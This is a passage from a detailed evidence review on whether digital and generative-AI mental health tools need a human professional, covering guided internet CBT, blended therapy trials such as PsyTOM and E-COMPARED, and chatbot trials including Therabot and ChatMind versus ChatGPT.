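Much of the argument for involving a professional is about the few people who deteriorate, but direct comparisons provide little evidence about them. In the trial for persistent physical symptoms, symptoms rose by at least half in five of the 76 guided patients and eight of the 78 unguided ones. These numbers are so small that guidance might have prevented several cases or none. The two groups also attributed similar shares of their negative experiences to the treatment, and very few patients rated any of these as extremely severe.

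It would help if a professional could predict who is likely to get worse without support. Duffy, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression and Anxiety in Adults*, report that age, sex, marital status, employment and education were not associated with deterioration in unguided treatment. A professional who controls access would therefore need more personal information about the patient than a registration form collects.

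The larger difficulty is that researchers select participants before they randomise them. Krämer and colleagues excluded people with bipolar disorder, schizophrenia, acute psychotic symptoms, current substance dependence or acute suicidality. They also had a plan for participants in any group who became suicidal during the trial. The research team was therefore responsible for selecting suitable users and responding to crises in both the guided and unguided groups. The trial could measure the value of a weekly conversation, but not what would have happened if nobody had screened the participants or watched for danger.

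### Does the supporter have to be a professional?

The evidence for guidance comes largely from trials in which the supporters were trainees or coaches rather than fully qualified professionals. Of the 25 guided trials for which Karyotaki and colleagues list the supporters' background, 14 used students or graduates in clinical psychology, six used lay people or others with limited training, and five used licensed psychologists or psychotherapists. They found no strong evidence that results differed between these groups.

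Some trials have randomised people to supporters with different qualifications. Titov and colleagues (2010) gave depressed Australians the same online course with support from either a clinician or a technician. Robinson and colleagues (2010) compared clinicians with non-clinicians for generalised anxiety disorder, and Kobak and colleagues (2015) did so for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Leung and colleagues tabulate the results, but each trial used its own symptom scale, so scores are comparable only within a row. Lower scores are better.

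| Trial | People supported by a clinician or non-clinician | Score with clinician | Score with non-clinician | Score in third group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titov and colleagues | 87 | 14.6 | 15.3 | 26.2 (control) |
| Robinson and colleagues | 97 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 11.3 (delayed treatment) |
| Kobak and colleagues | 59 | 15.3 | 15.6 | 16.3 (unguided) |

In the first two trials, whether people received the treatment mattered far more than the supporter's qualifications. Technicians also kept people in treatment at least as well as clinicians did. In Titov's trial, 33 of 43 people with a technician finished every lesson, compared with 32 of 47 with a clinician, according to van Ballegooijen and colleagues.

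However, clinicians did slightly better on symptoms in all three trials. Leung and colleagues' pooled effect size is 0.08. Its confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.17, seems to rule out anything but a small advantage, but is surprisingly narrow for 243 people. The usual formula for groups of this size gives a margin of about 0.25 in each direction, so clinicians could be moderately better.

Leung and colleagues also compared support from non-clinicians with no support. Across six trials, the effect size was 0.17 in favour of support, about the same as for guidance in general. But about three-quarters of the participants were in one trial of a stop-smoking programme, in which 14% of those with a supporter and 11% of those without had quit. The result is encouraging about coaches but provides little evidence about depression.

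These results concern only one of the professional's jobs, keeping the user engaged. A technician can help with that by asking whether Karim has done his exercise, but the trials don't show that a technician could recognise the early signs of mania or decide whether someone should start the programme.

### How the NHS supplies the supporter

In 2023 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, conditionally recommended several guided, digitally enabled therapies for adults with depression or anxiety disorders while researchers gather more evidence. Patients use them within the NHS's talking therapy services, where they are assessed and then supported by a therapist or other trained practitioner.

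Patients don't need to have a professional before they apply for this treatment, although it looks like tethered access because nobody gets it without one. Adults in England can refer themselves to these services, so someone in Karim's position could apply with no therapist and receive the programme and a supporter together.

Adding human support also creates problems. Duffy and colleagues report that a shortage of staff trained in internet-delivered therapy limits how far services can expand. A quarter of the 40 articles they reviewed also suggested that clinicians' negative attitudes towards these programmes can affect referrals or patients' results. If a professional controls access, a patient's chances of getting or benefiting from treatment may therefore depend partly on that professional's opinion of the software.

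### A supporter supplied with the programme

The trials mostly studied supporters who came with the programme. In the Selfapy trial, the trainee therapist and the participant had to get to know each other at the start, so the benefit the researchers measured came from a new person whose task was to help with that course. Participants could have other treatment, and some were already in psychotherapy, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to use the programme with their own therapist.

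Based on this evidence, a regulator could require anyone who sells a programme for moderate or severe depression to provide a trained supporter. A tether instead requires users to already have a human professional, and the trials provide much weaker evidence for that requirement.

Having a therapist also doesn't guarantee the kind of guidance that the trials tested. Ruth sees her therapist every two weeks, but he may spend the hour on her marriage or her medication and never open the programme. He does know her history, which might make his guidance more valuable than a new coach's. To find out, researchers would have to randomise people who already have a therapist to receive guidance from either that therapist or a new coach.

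## Does adding digital tools to therapy improve it?

Blended care, which combines a therapist's sessions with a digital programme, is the closest thing to tethered access that researchers have tested on a large scale. But the main blended trials enrolled people who were just starting therapy, whereas Ruth would add an AI coach to therapy she already has. They also used prewritten software, as the guided trials did.

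Trials of blended care can test whether therapy with software works better than the same therapy without it, whether it works as well with fewer hours from the therapist, or whether it works better than the software alone.

Reviews tend to combine answers to different questions. Erbe, Eichert and colleagues (2017), in *Blending Face-to-Face and Internet-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Mental Disorders*, covered many formats at once. *Blended Therapy From the Perspective of Mental Health Professionals* reports that they saw potential for saving therapists' time and reducing dropout, and that a later meta-analysis found an effect size of about 1.1 for depression. But that figure compares blended therapy with usual treatment, which could mean medication or standard medical care, so it is weak evidence of what software adds to therapy.

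### A twelve-week blended treatment

*The Clinical Effectiveness of Blended Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (Mathiasen, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) tested a schedule in which Danish patients with depression alternated between sessions with a psychologist and an online programme called NoDep. The schedule had 12 steps and took about 12 weeks.

| Weeks | Face to face with the psychologist | Online the following week |
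|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Learn about depression and the treatment; choose a helper | List problems and goals |
| 3–4 | Work out what keeps this patient's depression going | Keep a record of activities |
| 5–6 | Compare behaviour with personal values; start questioning thoughts | Plan activities, using the record |
| 7–8 | Examine negative automatic thoughts | Practise the same exercise |
| 9–10 | Plan an experiment in behaving differently; decide on extra modules | Do the experiment, with optional work on core beliefs or rumination |
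| 11–12 | Sum up and prepare for setbacks | Write a personal relapse-prevention plan |

The psychologist introduced each module in a session and could return to it later. NoDep delivered the modules in a fixed order, through video, audio and interactive exercises, and gave the patient a weekly symptom questionnaire. If a patient got worse or showed signs of suicidal intent, the clinic did a standard risk assessment. Staff also phoned or emailed patients who stopped using the programme.

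The Danish clinic was part of a larger European trial, E-COMPARED, whose therapists could follow their patients' progress online and exchange secure messages with them. Therapists had to spend about 15 minutes a week reviewing each patient's homework. If Ruth had this treatment, her therapist would know before the next session whether she had kept her activity record and what she had written in it.

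### The same therapy, with and without software

The best result for adding software comes from Kalde, Atik and colleagues (2026), in *Blended Cognitive Behavioral Therapy versus Standard Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Unipolar Depression*. They offered 283 German patients weekly CBT for 12 weeks and also gave about half of them an app called elona therapy. Therapists picked exercises for each patient from a library of more than 400 items. PHQ-9 scores fell by 7.0 points with the app and 4.7 without it, and symptoms at least halved for 40% of patients with the app and 26% without it. The paper gives an effect size of 0.62, but dividing the 2.2-point difference by the spread of final scores gives about 0.46, which is still close to moderate.

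The app may help less elsewhere than it did in this trial. Its maker, Elona Health, funded the trial, and two of the authors own shares in the company. To hide which group patients were in, the researchers told all of them that they would receive an app at a random time during the 12 weeks. The control patients therefore spent the trial waiting for an app, which may have made their therapy seem incomplete. Nobody measured whether the benefit lasted beyond week 12. Patients with the app also attended slightly more sessions (11.0 on average, compared with 10.1), and two earlier trials with equal numbers of sessions, including a pilot of the same app, found no significant advantage for depression.

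A much larger trial, PsyTOM, found no benefit. *Erhöhung der Effektivität ambulanter Richtlinien-Psychotherapie durch Blended Care mit transdiagnostischen Online-Modulen* (Behr, Böttcher and colleagues, 2025) reports that 179 therapists in ordinary German practices enrolled 1,159 patients with varied diagnoses. Half of the patients got access to TONI, a set of online modules that therapists could unlock whenever they thought it useful. After six months, both groups had improved by almost the same amount, with an effect size of 0.02 in favour of therapy without TONI. The trial was large enough to make even a small average benefit unlikely.

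In PsyTOM, 11 of 377 patients with TONI reported suicidal thoughts that they attributed to their treatment, compared with 2 of 383 without it. Behr and colleagues calculate that a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, although an exact test gives about 2%. The questionnaire asked about many possible side effects, so one such gap could still be chance. The groups reported similar numbers of side effects overall.

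The two main results may differ because of how therapists used the software. Kalde and colleagues' app was for a single condition and one kind of therapy, and they credit its regular use within CBT for their larger effect. PsyTOM's therapists could use TONI as much or as little as they liked. On average they unlocked seven of its 39 chapters, and patients spent about six hours on the platform. Kalde and colleagues didn't analyse how much patients used their app, so this explanation is plausible but untested. PsyTOM is probably the better guide to the effects of a tether, because a tether would require Ruth to have a therapist but wouldn't govern how her therapist used the software.

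### Fewer hours with the therapist

Software that doesn't improve therapy could still be valuable if it lets a therapist get the same results in less time. Thase, Wright and colleagues (2018) tested an especially large cut in therapist time in a trial of 154 people with depression. According to *Next-Generation Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, standard treatment was 20 sessions of 50 minutes, or 16 hours and 40 minutes in total. The computer-assisted group had one 50-minute session, 11 sessions of 25 minutes and nine online modules, which reduced the therapist's time to about five and a half hours. *Clinical Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Blended Treatment for Major Depression* (Riper, Kleiboer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shorter version was *non-inferior* about four months after the start.

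To test for non-inferiority, researchers set a margin before the trial, which is how much worse the new treatment could be and still be acceptable. After the trial, they calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments. The new treatment is considered non-inferior if the unfavourable end of the interval is within the margin.

Riper and colleagues report the results of E-COMPARED, which used this method with 835 people in nine countries. Their margin was an effect size of 0.20, or about 0.9 points on the PHQ-9. This was slightly stricter than the 0.24 that earlier research had proposed as the smallest difference that matters to patients. Positive effect sizes mean that blended care did worse. After 12 months, the effect size was −0.01, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.17. Since 0.17 is less than 0.20, blended care passed, though not by much. At six months, the interval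 ran from −0.39 to −0.04, so blended patients were doing slightly better than the others.

However, some of the comparison patients received no therapy. Six countries compared blended care with face-to-face CBT, but in Germany, Sweden and part of the Spanish trial, the comparison group got general practitioner care, which could include a referral for therapy in some places but could also mean watchful waiting. Germany was a large part of the trial, with 173 patients according to *Barriers and facilitators for the implementation of blended psychotherapy for depression* (Titzler, Saruhanjan and colleagues, 2018). When Riper and colleagues left Germany out, blended care still passed at three and six months but not at 12.

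Two other features of the trial could have favoured blended care. Before randomisation, 56% of patients preferred it and only 16% preferred usual treatment, so many of those assigned to usual treatment may have been disappointed. The main analysis also included everyone, whether or not they completed their treatment. This preserves the benefits of randomisation, but people who barely use a treatment make the two groups look more alike, which makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass.

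The two smaller trials compared blended care with face-to-face CBT more directly, but neither was conclusive. *Cost and Effectiveness of Blended Versus Standard Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Outpatients* (Kooistra, Wiersma and colleagues, 2019), a Dutch trial, compared ten face-to-face sessions plus nine online ones with 15 to 20 face-to-face sessions. Blended treatment took 19 weeks on average instead of 33, and there was no significant difference in how many patients were still depressed or had responded to treatment. With only 102 patients, though, the trial could easily have missed a real loss of benefit.

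The Danish trial replaced half of 12 face-to-face sessions with online modules. After three months, the face-to-face group's average PHQ-9 score was 7.7 and the blended group's was 9.9, even though the blended group had started out less depressed. The scores were similar at six months (7.0 and 6.8), but at 12 months the face-to-face group's was lower again, at 4.7 compared with 6.3. Mathiasen and colleagues used the same margin of 0.2 but had only 76 patients, so their confidence intervals extended far beyond it. The trial therefore doesn't show whether blended care is worse than face-to-face therapy or as good. Some of its patients are also in the E-COMPARED results, so the two trials aren't independent.

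| Trial | People | Therapist contact with software | Therapist contact in comparison group | Result for depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalde and colleagues | 283 | 11.0 sessions | 10.1 sessions | Better with the app at 12 weeks |
| Behr and colleagues | 1,159 | 16.6 sessions in six months | 16.4 sessions in six months | No difference |
| Thase and colleagues | 154 | About 5.5 hours | 16 hours 40 minutes | Non-inferior at four months |
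| Riper and colleagues | 835 | 3 to 12 planned sessions, depending on the country | CBT in six countries; GP care in some others | Non-inferior; less certain at 12 months |
| Kooistra and colleagues | 102 | 10 planned sessions | 15 to 20 planned sessions | No significant difference |
| Mathiasen and colleagues | 76 | 6 planned sessions | 12 planned sessions | Inconclusive |

A further trial should help, but its results have not yet been published. *Clinical and Cost-Effectiveness of Blended Cognitive Behavioral Therapy or Psychodynamic Therapy* (Luyten, Speybrouck and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for a non-inferiority trial comparing blended therapy with face-to-face psychotherapy.

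### How many more patients could a clinic treat?

The time saved matters most to people like Karim, because a clinic could use it to treat them. Suppose a clinic has ten therapists who each see patients for 20 hours a week, 48 weeks a year. Together they have 9,600 hours, enough to treat 800 patients a year if a standard course of therapy takes 12 hours.

If blending cuts the therapist's time per patient from twelve hours to six, the clinic can treat 1,600 patients instead of 800. But someone has to look at what patients do online. If that takes two of the six hours saved, the clinic can treat only 1,200, so losing a third of the time saved halves the number of extra patients.

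| Treatment | Therapist hours per patient | Patients per year |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face therapy | 12 | 800 |
| Blended, with no time for review | 6 | 1,600 |
| Blended, with review taking back a third of the saving | 8 | 1,200 |
| Blended, with 15 minutes of review a week for 12 weeks | 9 | 1,067 |

The last row uses the review time that E-COMPARED required. Reviewing then uses up half of the time saved, and the clinic can treat only a third more patients than before.

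All of these gains depend on therapists holding fewer sessions. In PsyTOM, therapists decided how many to hold, and patients with TONI had as many as patients without it. A clinic with those results would have paid for the software without treating any more patients.

E-COMPARED didn't produce the expected savings either. In its protocol, *Effectiveness of blended depression treatment for adults in specialised mental healthcare*, the Dutch team expected blended treatment to cost less than usual treatment. Across all nine countries, health care over 12 months cost an average of €4,159 per patient with blended care and €3,845 with usual treatment. The difference of €315 could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from a saving of €582 to an extra cost of €1,163. It also partly reflects the comparison with GP care, which takes less of a therapist's time than CBT does.

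### Would the software do as well alone?

None of the six trials in the table had a group that used the software without a therapist, so they can't show whether Karim would do worse with the programme alone than Ruth would with the programme and her therapist. But the case for a tether depends on the assumption that he would do worse, or at least be less safe.

Comparisons between separate trials suggest that the gap between face-to-face and digital CBT may be modest. *From Resistance to Redesign* describes a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which patients improved more, and were more likely to stick with treatment, in face-to-face CBT. The differences shrank once the researchers matched the groups for how ill people were at the start. Another meta-analysis, cited by Riper and colleagues, found no significant difference between online and face-to-face CBT in routine care. But it included only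 five trials, most of them small, and the online patients had a therapist's support. Neither result isolates what a therapist adds to software.

For many people, the only professional available is a family doctor. Ali, Alemu and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effectiveness of Computer-Assisted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression Among Adults*, analysed the costs of adding computer-assisted CBT to usual primary care for 175 people with mild to moderate depression. Treatment succeeded more often when the program was added, at a cost of $37,295 per quality-adjusted life year gained (the equivalent of one year in full health). A rule that accepted only therapists would exclude patients who have a family doctor but no therapist.

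Like the trials of guided programmes, E-COMPARED and the Danish trial can't show how well a professional protects people in a crisis, because they excluded anyone at high risk of suicide, as well as people with bipolar disorder, psychosis or substance dependence. In E-COMPARED, fewer than 5% of patients got reliably worse, whichever treatment they had.

### What happens in ordinary practice

Blended care plays almost no role in everyday German psychotherapy, according to Behr and colleagues. Most of the health apps that doctors and therapists there can prescribe were designed to be used on their own. A therapist can suggest that a patient use one alongside therapy or afterwards, but can't change its contents and usually can't see what it covers. Most of the apps also address only one disorder, although most therapy patients have more than one.

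TONI was an attempt to fix these problems, and its therapists did offer it. They unlocked at least one chapter for 92% of the patients with access, and 47% of those patients requested at least one module themselves. But these therapists had volunteered for a study of the tool, and they received a manual, introductory videos and live online training (Jordan et al., 2025, *Who blends in and why (not)?*). In the Danish trial, the clinic followed up with inactive patients. Much of this help is likely to disappear after a trial ends, while the extra work remains. Therapists and patients in PsyTOM named the extra time and their lack of routine with blended care as obstacles, although many of the therapists wanted to keep using TONI.

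Making the software easier to use doesn't seem to be enough to improve therapy. Patients gave TONI a usability score of 78 out of 100, which counts as good to excellent, but it made no difference to their symptoms. E-COMPARED's platforms scored 40, against a usual average of 68, yet its patients in blended treatment did at least as well as the others.

How therapists use the software in sessions may matter more. Five of nine PsyTOM therapists interviewed about this said that most patients didn't use modules the therapist had unlocked but never brought up. Patients used TONI more when the therapist set a particular module and discussed it at the next session. The patient interviews fit this. Six of ten patients whose symptoms had improved felt that TONI and their therapy were fully integrated, compared with one of ten whose symptoms hadn't. These samples are very small, and people who are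 getting better may find it easier to do the exercises and bring them to sessions.

Patients and therapists can see the same treatment differently. In E-COMPARED, patients rated their working relationship with the therapist higher in blended care than in usual treatment (4.0 compared with 3.4 out of 5), while therapists rated it lower (3.8 compared with 4.1). The difference in patients' ratings may be partly because some of the comparison group had only a GP. Preferences also vary among patients. Only 22% of patients in the Danish trial preferred blended care beforehand, and *Patients' perspectives on implementing fixed and flexible variants* (Sextl-Plötz, Titzler and colleagues, 2025) also found varied preferences among 40 German patients.

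Therapists also differ over whom they would offer the software. Eleven of the 14 whom Jordan and colleagues interviewed thought that anyone suited to outpatient therapy was in principle suited to blended care. But nine thought psychotic or dissociative symptoms might call for changes to the format, and 12 considered the patient's motivation essential. Thirteen said it would help to have a solid relationship with the patient before introducing the software. That favours Ruth, who already has such a relationship. But PsyTOM introduced TONI at the start of therapy, so it couldn't test whether TONI would have worked better if introduced later.

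## What do trials of generative AI show with and without clinicians?

Trials of generative chatbots are newer and mostly smaller than the guided and blended trials. In the best-known one, clinicians were reading the conversations.

### Therabot, with staff reading along

Nicholas Jacobson's team at Dartmouth College began developing the therapy chatbot Therabot in 2019 and trained it on therapy dialogues based on CBT. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults through national advertising on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for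 another four.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* reports that depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among chatbot users with depression, anxiety by 31% among those with generalised anxiety disorder, and concerns about weight and body image by 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved significantly more than the waitlist group at both four and eight weeks.

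The percentages compare users with their own starting scores, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. The trial compared Therabot only with a waitlist, so it did not directly test Jacobson's view that the results are comparable to gold-standard cognitive therapy with an outpatient provider. Heinz and colleagues recommend an active control group and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out that the eating disorder result came from participants without an established disorder, so it is more relevant to prevention than to treatment.

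About 95% of the group used Therabot, sending an average of 260 messages each over about six hours, and use rose at times such as the middle of the night. Clinicians monitored its replies, and Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, according to MedPath's *First Clinical Trial Shows AI Therapy Bot Effective for Depression and Anxiety*. Staff intervened roughly once for every 900 messages from users. They contacted participants 15 times because of safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct something Therabot had told them, such as medical advice.

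Almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no medication or other treatment. A rule restricting AI to people who already have a professional would have excluded them, as it would Karim. But the researchers had screened them, could read what they typed and were ready to step in. The trial is therefore good evidence for a chatbot with its own clinical team, but weak evidence for an unsupervised app. It also doesn't show that users need a professional who already knows them, since the staff who stepped in were strangers to most of them.

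Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial with Jacobson, likewise thinks that no generative AI is ready to work alone. He may be right, but the trial didn't test that, and nobody knows how the 15 safety cases would have ended if no one had been reading the conversations.

The team has been slow to release Therabot. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that it is in beta testing, that several trials in different clinical settings are finishing or about to start, and that Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company, Therabot Labs. Clinical Trials Finder's *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression* describes a registered study that is testing a version on 15 people with cannabis use disorder, without a control group. In August 2026 Therabot was still available only in approved research, and Heinz couldn't say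 when or whether it would reach the market (Valley News, 2026). Heinz also thinks some participants were disappointed when the trial ended, and the team now plans a formal hand-off at the end of each study. A tether would need a similar hand-off for people like Ruth when their therapy stops.

### A chatbot between NHS therapy sessions

Ruth's situation is closer to the one in *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (Habicht, Dina and colleagues, 2025), an observational study of 244 patients in group CBT at five NHS services. In the first session, therapists offered everyone Limbic Care, an app that used GPT-4 to turn the therapist's homework exercises into a conversation. The study compared the 150 patients who used the app with the 94 who kept to ordinary worksheets. Both groups attended the same therapy sessions.

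| Outcome | App users compared with worksheet users |
|---|---|
| Sessions attended | 1.65 more, after adjustment |
| Share of sessions missed | 15 percentage points lower |
| Dropped out of therapy | 23 points lower |
| Improved reliably | 21 points higher |
| Recovered | 25 points higher |

These gaps are suspiciously large, given that online modules added nothing to therapy in the much bigger PsyTOM trial. The obvious explanation is that patients in the NHS study chose whether to use the app. Someone who downloads a homework app in the first session is probably keener on homework, and perhaps on therapy, than someone who doesn't.

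Suppose the app has no effect, and 20% of keen patients drop out compared with 60% of reluctant ones. If 80% of app users are keen but only 25% of worksheet users are, 28% of app users and 50% of worksheet users will drop out. This 22-point gap is almost exactly what the study found. Patients who gave up after one session also had little time to become app users, which would widen the gap.

Habicht and colleagues adjusted for starting symptoms, gender and sexual orientation, and the groups had similar ages and waiting times. But they did not adjust for motivation, which matters most here. Patients who completed more exercises in the app also attended more sessions. This could be a dose effect, but it could just as easily be that patients who leave therapy have less reason to do its homework. The share of app users who engaged with the exercises fell from 79% in the first week to 19% in the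 sixth, so many can't have had much help from the app by the end.

Limbic, which makes the app, funded the study, and six of the seven authors are its employees or paid consultants. They estimate that the app generates £228 of value per patient, assuming it caused the whole 21-point gap in reliable recovery, but they also call for a randomised trial. The app may well help, since it makes homework easier to start and gives people somewhere to practise, but this study can't show by how much. It also can't show whether patients need a therapist to use the app safely, because everyone in the study had one.

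### What the pooled trials say about human help

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials and found an average effect size of 0.30 in favour of chatbots. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.004 to 0.59, so the average benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to moderate.

The 95% *prediction* interval is more useful to someone choosing an app. It estimates where the true effect of a chatbot in a new, similar setting would probably fall, and it runs from −0.85 to 1.67, or from serious harm to a very large benefit. A confidence interval for the average gets narrower as researchers add trials, but a prediction interval stays wide if some chatbots really work much better than others. Karim therefore can't infer much from the average of 0.30 about whichever app he might download.

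The trials also tested very different uses of AI. One gave students 20 minutes with Replika, a companion chatbot, and another used ChatGPT to answer patients' questions about anaesthesia before surgery. Zhang and colleagues report a total of 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes they list for the 14 trials add up to only about 2,375, so the larger figure probably counts many people more than once. They judged five of the trials to be at high risk of bias and none at low risk.

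Zhang and colleagues tested whether human assistance made a difference. Trials with assistance had effects 0.39 smaller than trials without it, but the difference shrank to 0.03 after they accounted for the type of chatbot and control group. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results don't show that clinicians add nothing, because of what counted as assistance.

Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as human-assisted even if somebody only introduced the chatbot in a single preparatory session. They list just three of the 14 trials as assisted, and two of those tested chatbots for practising English. They list Therabot as unassisted, even though clinicians were reading the messages, along with a trial in which physicians interpreted ChatGPT's answers for patients considering a knee replacement. The analysis therefore mostly compares chatbots for practising English with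 all the others. The English chatbots helped with a task rather than offering emotional support, and task-based chatbots did much worse in general. This probably explains why the apparent disadvantage of human assistance almost disappeared after the adjustment.

Even with better labels, three trials would be too few. Given the standard error of the adjusted figure, human assistance could add or subtract about 0.6, a larger effect than most treatments in this field have. Zhang and colleagues also excluded trials whose control group used a chatbot, so a trial of the same chatbot with and without a clinician would not have qualified.

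*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled a more uniform set of ten trials, all of chatbots that deliver CBT, with 1,301 participants. The chatbots reduced depressive symptoms by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups, but made almost no difference to anxiety (0.03). Although the review came out in November 2026, only two of the ten chatbots were generative, and the other eight chose from prepared replies. Yuan and colleagues excluded pilot studies, and found no new eligible trials when they searched again in August 2026. Their result therefore belongs mostly with the older evidence on unguided programmes, which shows effects of about the same size.

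### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Karim could still use ChatGPT under a tether, so it matters whether a purpose-built therapy chatbot would help him more. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomised people to three groups and analysed data from 147 of them. One group used ChatMind, a chatbot for solution-focused therapy, a brief treatment in which the client looks for small practical steps. Another talked to ChatGPT, mostly the GPT-4o model, about whatever was bothering them. Both groups were supposed to have nine sessions in three weeks. The control group had no chatbot.

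PHQ-9 scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind than in the control group, and by 0.44 more with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. People were more likely to finish all nine sessions with ChatGPT (62%) than with ChatMind (39%).

This trial was much closer to use without a clinician than the Therabot trial was. It excluded people in psychiatric treatment, and its protections were automated. ChatMind directed users to helplines if it detected crisis language, and ChatGPT had only its built-in safeguards. Unsupervised chatbots can apparently reduce depressive symptoms over a few weeks, at least among people who are not in treatment and volunteer to try one.

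But neither chatbot significantly improved scores on a second depression scale, or anxiety or well-being. With groups of 44 and 60 people, the comparison between the chatbots has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 standard deviations in each direction, so one could still be moderately better than the other. The researchers recruited some of the participants through a wellness app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

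Heinz told Valley News that there is "a big difference" between using Therabot and using ChatGPT for mental health symptoms. That might be true of Therabot, which was trained differently from ChatMind, but Kuta and colleagues' result is a reason to test the claim. If ChatGPT works as well as a therapy chatbot, a tether on therapy chatbots would leave Karim's symptoms little worse. It would also protect him very little, because he would have similar conversations with ChatGPT, and nobody would read them.

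### The missing comparison

No published trial appears to have randomised people to use the same generative chatbot with or without a clinician, a comparison the FDA's advisers thought might be necessary. A few studies have come close to doing so.

Danieli and colleagues ran a four-group trial in Italy in which some participants used a chatbot alone and others used it within traditional CBT. Yuan and colleagues include the trial in their review and report no significant difference between these two groups. This is the right kind of comparison, but the chatbot relied on prepared replies and the trial was very small, with eight people in the chatbot group in Yuan and colleagues' analysis.

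Limbic's app has been tested with and without clinicians, but in separate studies. Besides the NHS patients, Habicht and colleagues gave it to 113 people with some symptoms but no diagnosis. They used it as much or as little as they liked for four weeks, and 92 of them named a benefit. McFadyen and colleagues tested the app in a randomised trial of 540 people, which Zhang and colleagues list as having no human assistance. The people in these studies differed in too many other ways for anyone to work out what the NHS therapists added.

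*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* compared a GPT-3.5 chatbot with human therapists instead of combining them. The researchers switched the chatbot on only for scheduled sessions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it excludes the late-night conversations that many people want a chatbot for and that worry clinicians most.

The *Therapy and Tech Study*, a registered trial listed by Veeva and led by Sean Young at UC Irvine, would randomise 204 people already in individual therapy either to add a chatbot such as ChatGPT or to continue therapy as usual. It should show whether a chatbot helps people who already have a therapist, but not whether having a therapist makes the chatbot safer. It also excludes anyone who has ever been diagnosed with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, or hospitalised for suicidality, the people for whom a therapist's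 supervision might matter most.

A trial that tested a tether properly would need to separate the benefits of therapy from those of supervision. If one group gets a chatbot and a therapist while another gets only the chatbot, the first group will probably do better simply because therapy works. Five groups would help:

| Group | AI coach | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Therapist who can see the chats | Yes | Regular sessions; the therapist reads transcripts and gets alerts |
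| Therapist who can't see the chats | Yes | Regular sessions only |
| Safety team | Yes | Staff who don't know the user respond to alerts, day and night |
| Automated safeguards | Yes | None; the app shows crisis numbers |
| No coach | No | None; people can use any chatbot they already have |

Comparing the first two groups would show whether visibility matters, the problem in Sophie Rottenberg's case. Comparing the safety team with the therapists would show whether the professional has to be the user's own. Comparing the group without a coach with the safety team and automated safeguards would show what Karim loses or gains by being excluded.

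An ethics committee might object to the group with only automated safeguards, though Kuta and colleagues got approval for something similar by excluding people in psychiatric treatment. The developer could update the model during the trial and keep the comparison fair, as long as all four coached groups got each update at the same time. However, a clinician might add less with a newer model.

Symptoms would be easy to measure. Researchers could give everyone the PHQ-9, and about 700 people per group would be enough to detect a difference as small as the one guidance makes in older programmes. The trial would also need to count severe harms, such as suicide, suicide attempts and emergency admissions for psychosis or mania. Researchers should take these counts from medical and death records. If they used the chats, the groups with somebody reading them would appear to have more crises only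 because more of their crises would be noticed.

Severe harms are rare, which makes them very expensive to study. The approximate number of people needed in each group is:

people per group = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ is the rate of harm without a clinician and *p*₂ is the rate with one. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose that a clinician would prevent half of all severe harms, which is optimistic:

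| Severe harm without a clinician | With a clinician | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | About 900 |
| 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | About 47,000 |

In every row, the two groups would have roughly 70 severe events between them. The trial needs enough events, so the rarer they are, the more people it has to enrol. Therabot's trial had 106 users. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents among the 104 people in their two chatbot groups, but zero out of 104 is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

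A trial could enroll fewer people if it counted safety alerts instead, but an alert doesn't mean that someone was harmed. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants triggered an automated alert. Staff reviewed all the alerts within two hours and decided that none of the participants needed a call. Enrolling people at high risk would also allow a smaller trial, since more of them would come to harm. But chatbot trials have tended to exclude these people, and it would be hard to justify giving some of them a chatbot with nobody watching.

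## Can clinicians supervise AI conversations between sessions?

No trial has measured what a clinician's supervision adds to a generative chatbot, but companies already offer it. Grow Therapy's coach, which is similar to Ruth's, held 352,649 conversations over about ten months, and Scult and colleagues describe how the company oversees them. Smalley's *Building coach*, an account from Grow's engineering team, says that clients need an active or recent therapy appointment to use the coach. This makes it an example of tethered access, although "recent" doesn't specify how long clients can keep using it after they stop therapy.

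### Three layers of oversight

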